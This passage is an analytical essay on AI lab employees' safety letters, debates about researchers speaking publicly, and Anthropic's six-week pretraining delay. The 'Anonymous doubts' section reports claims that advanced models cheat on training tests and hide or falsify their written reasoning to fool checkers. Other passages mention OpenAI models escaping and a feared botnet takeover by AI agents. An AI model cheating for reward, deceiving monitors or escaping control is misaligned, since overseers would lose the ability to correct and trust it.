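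Signing the letter took more courage at Meta. Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a post the same day arguing that talk of AI doom and centralised regulation was itself more dangerous. Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed anyway, along with about 60 colleagues.

Nearly a quarter of the first-day signatories, 267 people, withheld their names. Some may have worked at Google or Meta, which had not endorsed the statement, and others may have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. But if many worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, they were nervous about publicly taking a position that their own executives shared.

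A sceptic could say the statement lets staff feel responsible without giving anything up. An engineer could sign it and go back to making the next model more capable the same day. She would also have a better answer for her worried friend, because she could say that she has asked for a way to slow AI development and that the government must now provide it. Huxiu mentions other critics, who suspect that companies losing their lead wanted regulators to change the rules.

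The companies do have a problem that they may be unable to solve alone. Suppose two of them must each decide whether to slow down. The table shows how good each outcome is for one company, and the other's position is the same.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 8 | 0 |
| Company races | 10 | 3 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and end up with 3, although both would prefer the 8 they could have had by slowing down. A joint declaration by their staff doesn't change this, because each company would still gain by breaking its word. If a government fined racers the equivalent of 4, racing would bring only 6 or −1, and both would slow down. On these numbers, the signatories were right to turn to the government. Competition law is another reason to involve it, since rivals that agree among themselves to hold back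 a product may be breaking the law.

But if the companies' leaders are as frightened as they say, winning the race may be worth less to them. If winning is worth 6 instead of 10, a company should slow down whenever it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do so too. In this case the companies lack trust, which they could start to build without a government. Each could promise to slow down if the others did, and let outsiders check. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, commented beside his signature that he would like AI companies to start designing mechanisms of this kind voluntarily.

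The signatories could have asked their employers for that conditional promise. It would have required nothing of a company unless its rivals agreed, and an executive who refused would have had to explain why. The sceptic's case rests mainly on this omission. In the signatories' defence, people who use the replacement argument ought to support a rule that binds everyone, and the signatories at least took a step towards one. Even outside critics thought this step mattered. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that such agreement across rival companies was "striking". Mowshowitz endorsed the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

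### Asking for everyone to stop

Some people outside the companies had already asked safety researchers to be bolder. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Ishual and Bagiński argued that many people who join AI companies to make AI safer privately consider the race unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on AGI to the present course. They thought these people should say so publicly.

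The table sets this demand beside other positions that people at AI companies have taken.

| Position | What the speaker's employer would have to do | Who has taken it |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of extinction deserves priority | Nothing | The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in 2023 |
| Governments should develop tools for slowing down | Nothing yet | The July signatories |
| Everyone should stop, including us | Stop if the others do | Joe Carlsmith of Anthropic, on superintelligence |
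| We will stop even if others carry on | Fall behind | Anthropic, if its safeguards were not ready, until February 2026 |

In the debate that followed on LessWrong, supporters of a public stance saw a big difference between calling AI risky and begging the world to shut down every AI company, including one's own. They argued that a politician who hears a safety researcher talk cheerfully about technical progress will assume the researcher finds the situation acceptable. The researcher could correct this with one sentence at the start of an interview, and would need to believe only that a global stop would be better, not that it is likely. Some supporters thought a dozen respected people at one company could make this view normal there.

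A safety researcher at Google DeepMind was unconvinced. The researcher thought a few less famous names would add little to Hinton's warning, and doubted that even 50 employees across the industry would join in. Senior managers might also come to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them, while a memo or a post in a company-wide chat would reach colleagues at less risk. The researcher didn't think a global ban was clearly the best policy, and believed nobody should have to call for something they don't believe in.

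The researcher expected a company embarrassed by an interview to refuse permission for the next one, and thought it was unlikely to fire anyone unless they kept defying instructions. This alarmed critics, because if staff can talk to the press only while leaving out their main conclusion, the public gets a misleadingly calm picture and the company can cite its safety team as proof that it has things under control. One critic argued that anyone in that position would do better to resign and say why.

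A former OpenAI researcher recalled being vaguely afraid to speak out while at the company, even during a period when leaving would have been no great loss. The researcher later suggested looking for things to say that a company could not punish without being obviously unjust, so that being fired for one of them would help make the point.

Losing influence is a serious loss for a researcher who has changed what a company trains or releases, but much less so for a domesticated doubter of the kind Thomson described. Researchers can tell which they are by listing the decisions they have changed. The risk of speaking also looks smaller than it did during that debate, at least at Anthropic, where several researchers publicly agreed with Coxon in September and apparently kept their jobs. The statement in July drew more than 1,000 names, although the DeepMind researcher had thought 50 unlikely.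 But its request was far milder, so it doesn't show how many would sign a call to stop everyone.

### Anonymous doubts about unreleased models

Staff were blunter when they spoke anonymously. The sources who told Mills in November that many colleagues doubted whether the strongest internal models could be released safely also described what frightened them. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at cheating to earn the reward. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch cheating. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a false version to satisfy whoever is checking. One researcher expected that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

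Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how severe the dangers were. This differs from the fear that executives will put profit first, because a good briefing might sway an executive who doesn't understand the danger but won't sway one who understands it and prefers the money.

People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would stop criminals from misusing them, but it would do little about a model that escapes or deceives its makers. Anthropic's spokesperson made the same point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but this is less relevant to what happens before release. The value of the requirements also depends on who can waive them, and OpenAI's earlier policy on "Critical" systems let the chief executive overrule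 the company's safety advisers.

Outsiders can't tell from either answer, or from the number of sources, how many employees share these fears. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably had around 10,000 staff. If one in ten people with serious doubts would talk to a journalist, 25 sources would suggest about 250 doubters, or 2.5% of the workforce, but if only one in a hundred would, they would suggest 2,500, or 25%. People who want training to stop also have more reason to contact a reporter than colleagues who are content.

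Other evidence supports some of what they said. Evan Hubinger had admitted under his own name that Anthropic was not clearly on track to control superintelligence, and within a week of Mills's report the company confirmed that it had paused general releases of new frontier models. No such evidence supports the accusation that executives are out of touch. Amodei's public warnings sound much like those of his worried staff, though he might not act as they would.

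### Amodei's essays and the training delay

Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei had called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The escape of OpenAI's models also worried him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of similarly misbehaving but more capable AI agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

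His plan had three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Finally, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces a reply in which Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised to admit such evaluators too.

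On November 22, Pachocki proposed more specifically that companies agree not to train models beyond shared capability limits until they have better ways to understand and monitor them. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that Pachocki would measure capability by how well a model predicts text it has never seen, with lower scores being better. The model behind the original ChatGPT scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to appear below 0.8. A shared number would help solve the trust problem between companies, provided outsiders could check it. Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

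On November 30, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) steps Anthropic would take without waiting for its rivals. It had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wanted a law setting this wait at 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

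These measures may have only a small effect on the arrival of dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) gives median estimates from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day wait for every new model at Anthropic | AI research becomes fully automated about 2 weeks later, nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
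| 60–90 day wait for every new model, across the industry | The same milestones come about 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

A six-week delay gains so little time because staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and the postponed model will benefit from what they learn. The group thinks its estimate of 2–3 days is slightly too low, and all these estimates are very uncertain. The group also wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it has little reason to be impressed by a smaller step. But nobody has published a rival estimate in which the time gained is large.

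Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing what Anthropic might lose from the delay, while the forecasters were estimating how much time it gives everyone else. Both could be right, because a delay can be a real sacrifice for a company and still hardly change when the danger arrives.

RogerDearnaley, commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), thought people were overlooking measures that were a bigger sacrifice for Anthropic. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. That is only about 3% of its workforce, but such people are scarce, and many of them had been making models more capable.

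Amodei still considered a full stop impossible and undesirable. He wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Staff who rely on this promise would have more protection if they knew what evidence would change his mind. Otherwise, as Saunders warned, the people deciding whether to stop will be judging the evidence during the race.

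### Whether staff pressure caused the delay

No executive has publicly said that staff pressure led to the delay, and no known leaked document shows that it did. Mills's report cannot have caused the delay, since Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned the delay in it. Earlier pressure from staff could have played a part. Amodei took the title of his essays from the July statement and linked to it, but he had signed it himself on the first day. If leaders helped write and promote the statement, they may have been persuading their staff as much as their staff were persuading them.

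Amodei's account of hiring is better evidence that staff have some influence. He says he asks recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. If so, researchers can pressure a company without signing anything, because it wants to hire them. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that candidates may name a practice just to seem a good fit. Amodei admits in a footnote that this method works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, which weakens the case for staying at the front of the race to make others behave better.

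Several other causes are at least as plausible:

- **Security.** Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, but the escape of OpenAI's models in July had shown what could go wrong. A company with more capable models also has more for thieves to steal.
- **Outside criticism.** Days before Anthropic's stock market listing, a coalition that included Nobel laureates declared in *The MisAnthropic Statement* that it was "not a safe AI company". More than 100 people, Coxon among them, protested outside its headquarters on the day of the listing, as Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports.
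- **Politics.** Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. A company that slows down voluntarily has more influence over the rules that follow.
- **Existing policy.** Anthropic had held models back before. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's statement in October that the company had kept its Mythos model back for four months.

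The delay also shows that Anthropic can act alone when it wants to. The company had earlier argued that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and achieve little else, according to the newsletter The Deep View, cited in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026). Six weeks is far short of a pause, but staff who are told that competition makes some safety measure impossible can now cite the delay as a counterexample from their own company.

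Investors did not seem to mind the pause. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. For an employee with 40,000 shares worth $50 each, a 7% rise would add $140,000. Employees who keep quiet about safety to protect the share price may therefore be overestimating what caution would cost them. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking were circulating at the time, and investors might react very differently if an employee accused the company of being careless.
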